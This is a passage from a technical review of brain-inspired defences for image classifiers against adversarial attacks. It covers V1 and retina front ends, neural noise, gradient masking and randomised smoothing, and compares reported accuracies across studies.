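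The last stage adds noise. A neuron in V1 responds differently each time the animal sees the same image, and the variance of its spike count is about equal to the mean. Dapello and colleagues scaled the units to an average response of 0.324 spikes, the average for monkey neurons over 25 milliseconds. They then added Gaussian noise with a variance equal to each unit's activation, during both training and testing. At the average response, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or 0.57, which is larger than the response. The later layers can still classify the image because they combine about 1.6 million of these units.

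Dapello and colleagues attacked the networks using PGD in three norms. The weaker attacks had limits of 1/1020 (L∞), 0.15 (L2) and 40 (L1), and the stronger ones had limits four times as large. Even the stronger L2 limit is only about a third of the change needed to turn one pixel from black to white. The gradients passed through the whole VOneBlock, and each step averaged ten of them to reduce the effect of the noise. The attacks passed two of the usual checks: accuracy fell to zero as ε grew, and extra steps did more damage. The table shows the results for ResNet50:

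| | Clean | White-box attacks | Corruptions (ImageNet-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ ε = 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Trained on adversarial noise and stylised images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |

The paper's main result is an 18-point gain on perturbed images, which is the average of a 35-point gain under attack and a gain of about one point on corruptions. The gains on corruptions were in noise, blur and digital distortions such as compression, rather than in weather effects such as fog. Adding a VOneBlock also made two other CNNs, AlexNet and CORnet-S, much more robust to attack.

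VOneNet's accuracy under attack nearly matched that of the adversarially trained network, but these attacks were easy for the latter, which had trained against an L∞ limit at least four times as large. The attacks lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 10 points from its clean level and VOneNet's by 21.

### Which parts of the V1 model do the work

Dapello and colleagues then removed or changed one part at a time and retrained the network. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the full VOneNet:

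| Change to the VOneBlock | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter parameters drawn evenly, not from monkey data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No high-frequency filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No low-frequency filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Under adversarial attack, VOneNet's noise matters far more than any of its other components. Without it, the network would score about 20.5%, only four points above the standard ResNet50. On corrupted images the noise does slight harm, and the version without it scores about 41.5%. The small gain on corruptions therefore comes from the V1 filters and cells, but nearly all the gain under attack also requires the noise.

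Noise explains only part of the gain, though. When Dapello and colleagues added the same noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, average accuracy over attacks and corruptions rose by less than half as much as with the full VOneBlock. Much of the benefit comes from training with noise. When they trained with noise but switched the noise off during the attack, over half the gain in robustness remained.

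### Whether the monkey measurements matter

Drawing the filters' parameters evenly from the same range had no clear effect on accuracy under attack. It lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.1 points, nearly all of the 1.2 points that the whole VOneBlock had added.

In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) compared two versions of a ResNet18 with a noiseless VOneBlock in front. One version drew its filters from the monkey data and the other drew them from uniform distributions. They trained each version four times on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. Mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions was 22.1% for the standard network, 23.9% with the monkey distributions and 21.8% with the uniform ones. The monkey version beat the uniform version on every corruption.

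Part of the reason may be that size and spatial frequency are correlated in real V1 neurons, so some combinations that hardly occur there are included when filters are sampled evenly. Barbulescu and colleagues estimated each group of filters' influence on the next layer by multiplying the number of filters, their average response and their average weight. In the evenly sampled version, much of the influence came from finely striped filters that are rare or absent in the monkey data. The researchers argue that the version based on monkey data isn't simply blurring the image, since both versions have similar numbers of high-frequency filters.

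The word "necessary" in their title is too strong, because they compared only two distributions. Another that avoids the troublesome filters without using animal data might do as well. The advantage is only two percentage points, and they ran no adversarial attacks.

Evidence from simpler images is similar. *Bioinspired CNNs for border completion in occluded images* (2026) reports that a CNN with biologically inspired filters consistently beat LeNet5 on digits, letters and clothing partly hidden by stripes or grids. However, LeNet5 is a weak baseline because it is a small CNN from the 1990s.

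### Adding the stages before cortex

The VOneBlock applies its filters directly to the pixels, although V1 receives signals that the retina and LGN have already processed. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) added a model of that processing.

Their RetinaBlock first adapts to the light level. It replaces each pixel value x with

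x′ = (x − m) / m

where m is the average brightness of the surrounding area. A pixel of 0.6 in an area averaging 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the whole scene is half as bright, the values are 0.3 and 0.25, and the result is still 0.2.

The block then applies difference-of-Gaussians filters, which subtract a broad local average from a narrow one and so respond to spots that differ from their surroundings. Three of its four channels compare colours, like the retina's midget cells. The fourth ignores colour, like the parasol cells, and also divides its output d by the local contrast:

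d′ = d / ( 0.3 + √(local average of d²) )

This boosts weak contrast relative to strong contrast. The constants come from physiological measurements.

Piper and colleagues tested the RetinaBlock alone, the VOneBlock alone and the two in sequence, all without noise. They used Tiny ImageNet and trained every network four times. The corruption figures are averages over all 15 types:

| Front end | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, corrupted | VGG16, clean | VGG16, corrupted |
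|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 22.0% | 45.1% | 16.8% |
| V1 | 57.4% | 24.3% | 43.1% | 17.3% |
| Retina and LGN | 57.6% | 24.7% | 43.7% | 19.1% |
| Both | 55.7% | 26.0% | 43.6% | 20.4% |

Using both front ends worked best for each CNN. Some of the gains are consistent with how the front ends work. For example, fog lowers contrast, and the RetinaBlock raised VGG16's accuracy on foggy images from 14.0% to 17.4%, while the VOneBlock made no difference. But even the best network misclassified about three-quarters of the corrupted images.

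It is unclear how much of this requires modelling the retina. Piper and colleagues acknowledge that their RetinaBlock resembles normalisation methods already used in CNNs, and they leave testing its individual parts to future work. A control that replaces the RetinaBlock with ordinary local normalisation would help settle the question. Piper and colleagues also ran no adversarial attacks.

### Wavelets in place of V1

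Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, ran a control that the other V1 studies lack. They replaced the VOneBlock with a wavelet scattering transform, a standard tool in signal processing. A wavelet is a wave confined to a small area. The transform filters an image with wavelets of several widths and orientations, keeps the magnitude of each response, filters those magnitudes again, and averages the results over small neighbourhoods. None of its settings came from animal data. They added Gaussian noise of constant size to the output and tuned only that size.

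They tested both front ends on CIFAR-10 with a three-layer CNN and an L∞ limit of 8/255, 32 times Dapello and colleagues' weaker limit. PGD took 20 steps and averaged ten gradients at each. Below, "neuronal noise" means the VOneBlock's own noise, and σ is the standard deviation of the constant noise:

| Front end | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, neuronal noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
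| V1, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random fixed filters, neuronal noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelets, constant noise, σ = 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets, constant noise, σ = 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| None, adversarially trained | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The fairest comparison is between the three networks with clean accuracy of 56 to 59%. Under PGD attack, accuracy was 9.5% for the V1 model, 20.7% for the wavelet network and 31.5% for the adversarially trained network.

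The PGD figures are a better guide than the AutoAttack column, which puts the wavelets ahead of adversarial training but isn't reliable for the noisy networks. AutoAttack should do more damage than PGD, as it does to the adversarially trained network. It does much less damage than PGD to the noisy networks, even in the version meant for random models.

Su and Kempe also conclude that the V1 model needs its neuron-like noise, because constant noise left it with almost no accuracy under PGD. But the amount of noise may matter more than its form. By their formula, the neuron-like noise has a standard deviation of about 0.76 when a unit is silent and more when it is active, while the largest constant noise they tried with the V1 filters was 0.35.

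The brain's filters may still matter despite this result. Wavelets of this kind are oriented stripes that fade at the edges, much like Gabor filters, and taking the magnitude of a response is close to what a complex cell does. The general kind of filter appears to matter, since random filters with neuronal noise were almost useless under PGD. But the wavelets lack the parameter distributions from monkeys, the division into simple and complex cells, and noise matched to spike counts. If a front end without any of these details is twice as robust, they are not needed for robustness to attack at this level.

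Su and Kempe tuned the wavelets' noise but kept the VOneBlock's default settings, whereas Barbulescu and colleagues changed its field of view and spacing to suit small images. A VOneBlock adjusted for CIFAR-10 might do better in this comparison. Su and Kempe also did not test corruptions, where the monkey distributions made a difference.

### Sampling an image as the eye does

Unlike a camera, which records the whole image at the same resolution, the retina samples most densely at the point where the eye is looking and more sparsely further out. The eye moves several times a second. At each distance from the centre of gaze, the primary visual cortex (V1) has neurons with several sizes of receptive field (the area of the image that a neuron responds to). Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues tested uneven sampling and multiple receptive field sizes in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial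 Robustness*.

The "retinal fixations" model resamples the image around a point, keeping fine detail there and less detail elsewhere, and passes the result to a ResNet. It does this for five points and averages the scores. The "cortical fixations" model takes four crops around each point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, shrinks them all to 40 by 40, and gives each to its own branch of the network. A non-biological control, "coarse fixations", gives ordinary crops from five positions to a standard network, so any advantage over it can't come just from averaging five views.

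On clean ImageNet images, the standard network scored 59.5%, the control 61.3%, retinal fixations 62.9% and cortical fixations 56.3%. Under attack, both biological models usually beat the better of the two baselines for ε up to 0.02, or about 5/255. The gain ranged from zero to about 30 points, depending on the dataset and attack, and disappeared at larger ε.

Vuyyuru and colleagues passed the gradient through the sampling step in every attack. Most attacks used only five PGD steps, but the gain hardly changed with 20 steps, which makes gradient masking less likely. Retinal sampling therefore seems to give some real protection against small perturbations without reducing clean accuracy. It doesn't replace adversarial training, because it fails against perturbations of the size that defences usually have to withstand.

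### A filter that the attack ignored

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, modelled an earlier step. Neighbouring light-sensitive cells in the retina are joined by gap junctions, small channels that let current flow directly between them. The model has one cell per pixel, with a voltage V that obeys

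C · dVᵢ/dt = −g_L (Vᵢ − E) + Σⱼ g (Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

C is the cell's capacitance and Iᵢ the current produced by its pixel. The first term on the right pulls the voltage towards a resting level E at a rate set by g_L. The sum runs over the cell's neighbours, and g is the strength of the gap junctions. Current flows from a cell to neighbours with lower voltage, so the grid smooths away isolated differences between pixels. The simulation runs for 300 milliseconds, and each cell's peak voltage becomes a pixel in the image that the CNN receives.

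On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, three CNNs with this filter kept 44% to 68% accuracy under 30 steps of PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.03, close to 8/255. JPEG compression and coarser pixel values, two simple non-biological defences, left accuracy at about 10%. When Yue and colleagues also trained the filtered networks with salt-and-pepper noise, accuracy rose to between 69% and 85%.

These figures are less remarkable than they would be for a white-box attack that included the filter. Yue and colleagues computed each perturbation on the CNN alone, then filtered the perturbed image and classified the result. Two of the three noise-trained networks also did better under PGD than under single-step FGSM, even though PGD could change each pixel twice as much.

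Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as a 600-layer recurrent network so that gradients could pass through it. Attacks that used these gradients succeeded, and the gain in robustness disappeared. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the filter probably masks the gradient. They suggest that the brain may still benefit, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. But an attacker with a good enough model of the retina could compute the gradient outside the brain, as Yue and colleagues did with the rewritten filter.

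A fair test of a front end requires letting gradients through it, but that alone doesn't make the test fair. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a fully differentiable front end, with no biological motivation, that still masked gradients to a remarkable degree.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made the most impressive claim for an eye-inspired defence. They note that tiny involuntary eye movements called microsaccades constantly shift the image on the retina, and that larger movements change how sharply each object appears. They suggest that a brain classifying this changing stream of images is harder to fool than a network that sees one fixed image.

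The network receives four copies of each CIFAR image at once, one at the original 32 pixels across and three reduced to 16, 8 and 4 pixels and then enlarged again. Each copy gets its own random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour. To fool the network, a perturbation must therefore work at several resolutions and positions at once.

The other half of the defence has no biological basis. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that an attack on a network's final answer often leaves the intermediate layers unaffected. They trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the answers with a rule called CrossMax, inspired by a type of auction. CrossMax subtracts each classifier's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all the scores for that class, and takes the median or third-highest result for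 each class.

For example, suppose three classifiers score "dog" and "car" as (5, 2), (4, 1) and (0, 20), where an attack has caused the third pair of scores. Averaging picks "car" by 7.7 to 3. CrossMax changes the scores to (0, −3), (0, −3) and (−20, 0), then takes the median for each class. It picks "dog" by 0 to −3, because one badly fooled classifier can't determine the medians.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported these accuracies under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, without any adversarial training:

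| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Plus intermediate layers, combined by CrossMax | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks, combined by CrossMax | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Best adversarially trained model on RobustBench at the time | 73.7% | 42.7% |

Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could interpret. When an attack started from a blank image and targeted a particular class, the result looked somewhat like that class. Other robust networks behave this way, so the resemblance seemed to be further evidence that the robustness was real.

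Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that most of the defence's apparent robustness was not real. They trained the defence with its designers' public code and reproduced a high score under AutoAttack. When they then plotted the loss around an image, it was full of spikes, which trap an attack that follows the gradient. They also retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial perturbation nearby, but the original attack found it only 60% of the time.

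Their own attack makes perturbations on a copy of the network that averages the layers' answers instead of using CrossMax, then tests them on the real network. It also averages gradients over many draws of the random noise. Accuracy fell as they added each improvement:

| Attack at ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
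| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Plus averaging over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Plus further averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from 100 test images, so they are uncertain by a few percentage points, far less than the drop from 62% to 11%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2017 was about four times as accurate on CIFAR-10 at the same ε, though under a simpler attack.

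The first version of the evaluation, which reported that accuracy fell almost to zero, contained an error. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's perturbation from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

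With the limit enforced, Fort measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test of a stronger model that used all 54 layers. That is higher than Zhang and colleagues' 13.6%, but the two tests used different models and attacks. Both figures are less than half of the 48% first reported.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as an error. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the network did. If a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see in such small pictures, some of the network's "errors" may be reasonable. The demonstration used only two images and a restricted list of answers, so it can't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable.

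CrossMax, which doesn't imitate the eye, caused much of the gradient masking. The random noise added to imitate the eye also caused some. Zhang and colleagues attacked the complete defence, so their results don't show how much of the remaining 11% comes from processing the image at several resolutions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 41.4% for the multi-resolution part alone, but they measured it with AutoAttack, which had overestimated the full defence's accuracy by about 50 points.

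## Random variability in neural responses

Without noise, VOneNet is hardly more robust to attack than an ordinary ResNet50, and the wavelet front end that outperformed it drops to 0%. The noise imitates the variability of neurons in the cortex. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues point out that neurons closer to the sense organs respond much more consistently, which has led many researchers to wonder whether the cortex's variability has a purpose.

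Noise can make a network more robust by changing what it learns and by masking small perturbations when the network classifies an image. It can also make the attacker's gradients unreliable, so that a fragile network appears robust.

### Wider margins from noisy training

Suppose a classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, and an example lies at a distance m from it on the correct side. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the example in every direction, the chance that it crosses the boundary is

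P(error) = Φ( −m / σ )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. As with a spiking neuron near its threshold, the chance falls quickly with distance, to 0.1% at 3σ. Training lowers the number of such errors by moving the boundary away from the examples, and a perturbation then has to be longer to reach it.

This only works if the noise is large. In the simple classifier from the first section, the image with a score of 0.5 lies 0.90 from the boundary. An attack at ε = 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, easily enough to cross the boundary, but random noise of the same size per pixel almost never crosses it. Training on such noise therefore does little to move the boundary, which fits the tiny benefit Goodfellow and colleagues got from it. For one noisy copy in six to cross, σ would have to be 0.9, nearly the whole range from black to white.

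### Overlapping responses

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) investigated how VOneNet's noise helps in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*. They compared VOneNet with a standard ResNet50, an adversarially trained ResNet50, and a version of VOneNet that used Gaussian noise of constant size instead of neuron-like noise.

They treated a layer's response to an image as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Fifty perturbed versions of an image produce a cloud of fifty points. In a noisy network, showing the unchanged image fifty times also produces a cloud.

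Adversarial training kept the cloud of responses to perturbed versions of an image at about the same width from layer to layer. In VOneNet the cloud widened, as it did in the standard network, but VOneNet's responses to the clean image are already so spread out that a small perturbation adds little.

The main measure was *capacity*, the largest number of clouds per unit that a linear classifier can sort into two arbitrary groups. In a network without noise, a clean image produces a single point, and the capacity for single points is 2. In VOneNet, the capacity for clean images was 0.13 just after the noise and 0.91 near the output. Small perturbations hardly lowered it further, but they lowered the standard network's capacity considerably.

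Overlap protects a network because later layers can't treat a perturbed image differently if its response could equally have come from the clean one. If every unit has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the perturbation shifts the whole response by a length Δ, the best possible observer can tell from one response whether the image was perturbed with probability

P(correct) = Φ( Δ / 2σ )

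That is 54%, close to guessing, when Δ is a fifth of σ, and 98% when Δ is four times σ. The protection therefore disappears as ε grows.

Dapello and colleagues tested how much clean and perturbed responses overlap by training a linear classifier to tell them apart. As expected, the classifier did worse on smaller perturbations. But the test may exaggerate the overlap because they first compressed VOneNet's 1.6 million noisy units into 5,000 random combinations, and a small shift spread over many units is easier to detect in the full set.

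### The same effect in hearing

They also built a network that recognises which of 793 words occurs in the middle of a two-second recording. A fixed model of the ear splits the sound into frequency bands, they add Gaussian noise to these bands, and a ResNet50 identifies the word from the noisy bands. They used PGD to perturb the sound wave itself, with 32 steps and an L∞ limit of 0.001.

The most robust network had noise with a standard deviation of 0.125, slightly less than the average signal. It was only a little less accurate under attack than an adversarially trained network. When Dapello and colleagues switched off the noise after training, the network lost some robustness but remained clearly more robust than one that had never had noise. The geometry of its responses also resembled that of the adversarially trained network. Switching the noise back on changed the geometry and made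 the network more robust again. This is good evidence that noise helps separately in training and in testing.

The attack averaged eight gradients at each step, and averaging more made no difference. However, the network is an odd model of the brain because it adds noise at the stage just after the ear, where real neurons are relatively consistent.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Noise that hides a perturbation can also hide the differences between classes. Dapello and colleagues trained small V1-style networks on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of constant Gaussian noise, then attacked them with 64 steps of PGD, averaging 64 gradients at each step. As the noise increased, clean accuracy fell. Accuracy under attack rose at first, then fell because the responses to different classes had begun to overlap. The best amount of noise depended on the strength of the attack.

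Neuron-like noise, which grows with each unit's activity, was more forgiving. With more of it, accuracy under attack levelled off instead of falling.

### Attacking the average response

A random network gives the attacker a different gradient each time, even for the same image. An attack that follows one of these gradients is aimed at a version of the network that won't exist when the image is classified. The attacker should aim at the average output instead. If f(x, r) is the output for image x and random draw r, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

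∇ₓ E[ f(x, r) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(x, r) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(x, rᵢ)

Attackers estimate it from k draws at every step, a method known as *expectation over transformation*.

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, explain the effect of k geometrically. If the boundary is flat and the attack's direction differs by an angle α from the shortest route to it, the perturbation must be 1/cos α times as long. Suppose the random part of each gradient has, on average, v times the squared length of the average gradient. Then, roughly,

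cos α = 1 / √(1 + v/k)

With v = 24, an attack based on one draw of the noise must be five times as long as the shortest successful attack. Ten draws reduce that to 1.8 times, and a hundred to 1.1 times. Taking many steps also helps the attacker, because errors in different steps partly cancel. But Däubener and Fischer show that extra draws can't remove the effect entirely, since the network draws fresh noise when it makes its prediction.

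Attackers have broken several random defences by averaging gradients over repeated random choices. One defence, which switched off units at random, had been tested with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients, also fixed a numerical fault in the backward pass, and reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031. Another defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture. It kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

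Adversarially trained networks can mislead in the same way. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random heterogeneous spiking neural network for adversarial defense*, compared their own random spiking network with three random networks of ordinary units. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255:

| Source of randomness | Clean | One draw per step | Ten draws per step |
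|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 84.4% | 65.5% | 27.3% |
| Normalisation | 89.5% | 42.7% | 26.4% |
| Filters | 90.0% | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| Leak of spiking neurons | 90.1% | 43.5% | 40.2% |

The network with random weights seemed the most robust by 22 points, but came third once the attack averaged its gradients.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that masked gradients are often the main source of robustness in defences that inject noise, and that passing the five usual checks does not rule this out.

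### Noise with a structure

So far, the noise in each unit has been independent of the noise in the others. In the cortex it is correlated, so neurons tend to vary together in particular patterns. Correlations matter because only noise that points across the decision boundary can push an example over it. If u is a unit vector pointing straight across the boundary and C is the noise's covariance matrix, the earlier formula becomes

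P(error) = Φ( −m / √(uᵀCu) )

Preble and colleagues reasoned that noise should be largest in the directions that perturbations move the network's response. Training would then widen the margin in those directions without making the classes harder to tell apart in others.

They trained a small CNN on Fashion-MNIST and recorded how its second layer's response changed when they attacked or corrupted the images. They calculated the covariance of those changes, added Gaussian noise with the same covariance to the layer, and retrained the later layers on clean images. Two controls had independent noise with the same total variance. In one, the noise was the same size in every unit, and in the other its size varied from unit to unit. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs:

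| Test | No noise | Independent, equal | Independent, varied | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.16 | 0% | 9% | 13% | 35% |
| Auto-PGD, ε = 0.16 | 0% | 4% | 8% | 33% |
| Square Attack, ε = 0.16 | 6% | 59% | 71% | 75% |
| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 29% | 64% |
| Rotation | 28% | 30% | 31% | 63% |
| Black square over part of the image | 46% | 44% | 48% | 78% |
| Elastic distortion | 79% | 79% | 79% | 77% |

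The gains on corruptions are large and can't be due to masked gradients. But the noise for each test came from the same corruption at the same strength, so the network indirectly received information about the test. Noise from one corruption usually gave little or no benefit on others. Geirhos and colleagues found much the same when they trained networks directly on corrupted images, a simpler method that would have been a useful control here.

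Noise fitted to one attack also protected against others, as did noise based on the network's responses to images with Gaussian noise. Under Auto-PGD at ε = 0.18, accuracy was 33% with the Gaussian-based noise and 25% with noise based on Auto-PGD itself. At ε = 0.04, the Auto-PGD-based noise did better, with 72% compared with 69%. The protection probably transfers because the early layers amplify small changes of any kind in similar directions. If so, the correlated noise has roughly the same effect as Gaussian noise on the pixels would have after passing through those layers.

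Preble and colleagues also found noisy pixels about as effective against weak and moderate attacks, but less effective against strong ones. Correlations also mattered less in the first layer. With noise in that layer and ε = 0.10, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 56% with varied independent noise and 49% with correlated noise.

They don't report averaging gradients in their attacks, so all the white-box figures may be too high. Even so, adversarial training reached 74% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.10, compared with 57% for correlated noise. They also acknowledge that a brain couldn't calculate the covariance as they did, from matched pairs of clean and altered images. It would need a local learning rule that produced a similar result.

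### Spiking neurons with a random leak

Wang and colleagues took their inspiration from two features of the brain: neurons differ from one another, and each responds differently from trial to trial. In their spiking network, the leak is random:

U[t] = λ · U[t−1] + (1 − λ) · input[t], with λ = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

U and λ have the same meaning as before, and U returns to zero after a spike. Every neuron draws a new z at each time step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so λ is usually between 0.27 and 0.73.

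The baselines were a spiking network with the same fixed leak in every neuron, and one in which each neuron learned its own fixed leak. All three had the same architecture and the same adversarial training. The attacks below had 50 steps, ε = 8/255 and ten draws per step:

| Dataset and leak | Clean | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same for all | 89.6% | 41.1% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10, learned for each neuron | 89.4% | 41.3% | 26.5% |
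| CIFAR-10, random | 90.2% | 40.4% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100, same for all | 68.1% | 23.3% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100, learned for each neuron | 67.4% | 22.9% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 68.4% | 23.3% | 23.6% |

Differences between neurons did not improve robustness by themselves. Randomness made no difference under PGD but added 9 to 12 points under Auto-PGD. The random network is more robust when each network is judged by whichever attack was stronger against it.

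That conclusion depends on Auto-PGD working equally well on both kinds of network, which is doubtful. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD was about 15 points stronger than PGD against the fixed networks, but less than two points stronger against the random one. Random changes in the loss may disrupt Auto-PGD's step-size adjustment.

The attacks probably used enough draws. Two gradients of the random network for the same image had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, which corresponds to v = 1.7 in the formula above. With that v, ten draws give a cos α of about 0.92, and Wang and colleagues found that accuracy stopped falling beyond ten draws. But they used only one surrogate gradient for the spikes, and the adaptive surrogates described earlier might lower all these figures.

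Another of their experiments shows how much robustness depends on randomness during the attack. Reducing the variance of z in a trained network from 1 to 0.75, without changing its weights, lowered accuracy under Auto-PGD from 38.7% to 27.7%, close to that of the fixed networks. The sound-recognition network, by contrast, kept much of its robustness with no noise. When Wang and colleagues tried to learn the variance during training, it shrank towards zero, so they had to set it by hand.

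### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also provide a guarantee that no attack can break, without any biological motivation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classify many noisy copies of the image, and take the most common answer. If the most common class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, they prove that no perturbation with an L2 length below

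radius = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1:

radius = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

The proof relies on overlap, as in VOneNet. A perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the shifted cloud still overlaps the original, in which 90% of copies are classified correctly. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation, and the correct class still gets a fraction Φ(1.28 − length/σ) of the copies. That fraction is 81% for a perturbation of length 0.1 and falls to 50% only at a length of 0.32.

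For a linear classifier, the radius equals the distance to the boundary. In the earlier example, the image lies 0.90 from the boundary, and noise with σ = 0.25 gives p₁ = 0.99985 and a radius of 0.90.

Cohen and colleagues certified ResNet-50s on 500 ImageNet images. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with at least the stated radius:

| Noise (σ) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
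|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

More noise allows a larger radius but lowers clean accuracy, the same trade-off as in the V1-style networks. Unlike accuracy under PGD, certified accuracy can't fall when someone finds a better attack. Its only uncertainty comes from estimating p₁ with a limited number of copies, and Cohen and colleagues kept the chance of a wrong certificate to 0.1% per image.

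The guarantee covers L2 perturbations and is weak for L∞ ones. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers all L∞ perturbations only up to a third of one 8-bit step. That still covers the weaker L∞ attack on VOneNet, which changed each pixel value by at most a quarter of a step.

Certification is also slow. It took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 pictures takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Classifying without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per picture and reached 65% accuracy.

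The theorem applies to any classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier remains accurate on noisy inputs. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show that certified accuracy drops sharply for networks trained only on clean images. Their method replaces most of the noisy copies with an analytic approximation, which reduces the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold.

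### Whether biological noise adds anything

In the most direct comparison, a VOneNet with constant Gaussian noise was only marginally less robust than one with neuron-like noise, and Dapello and colleagues conclude that neuron-like noise isn't necessary. Su and Kempe found constant noise nearly useless in the V1 model, but they used less of it. The amount of noise therefore seems to matter much more than whether it follows the statistics of real neurons.

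The location of the noise matters. Noise gave VOneNet more protection after the V1 filters than after an ordinary first layer. In Wang and colleagues' spiking network, a random leak in the first third of the layers gave almost all of the gain under Auto-PGD. Noise inside a network is also more practical than smoothing, because VOneNet classifies an image in one pass while smoothing needs a hundred or more. Unlike smoothing, though, it gives no guarantee of robustness.

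Constant Gaussian noise inside a network could provide a robustness guarantee. If the layers before the noise never stretch a perturbation by more than a factor K, Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies at the noisy layer, and the guaranteed radius for the image is the radius at that layer divided by K. Estimating p₁ would again take many passes through the network. Neuron-like noise doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions, because a perturbation that changes a unit's response also changes the size of that unit's noise.

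## Feedback and recurrent processing

A standard CNN passes information once, in one direction, from the image to the label. The visual cortex also sends signals backwards, from areas that respond to whole objects to areas that respond to edges and small patches (*top-down feedback*). Neurons within an area also influence one another through *lateral* connections. A network with either kind of connection is *recurrent*, meaning that it updates its activity several times for the same image, each time using its earlier activity.

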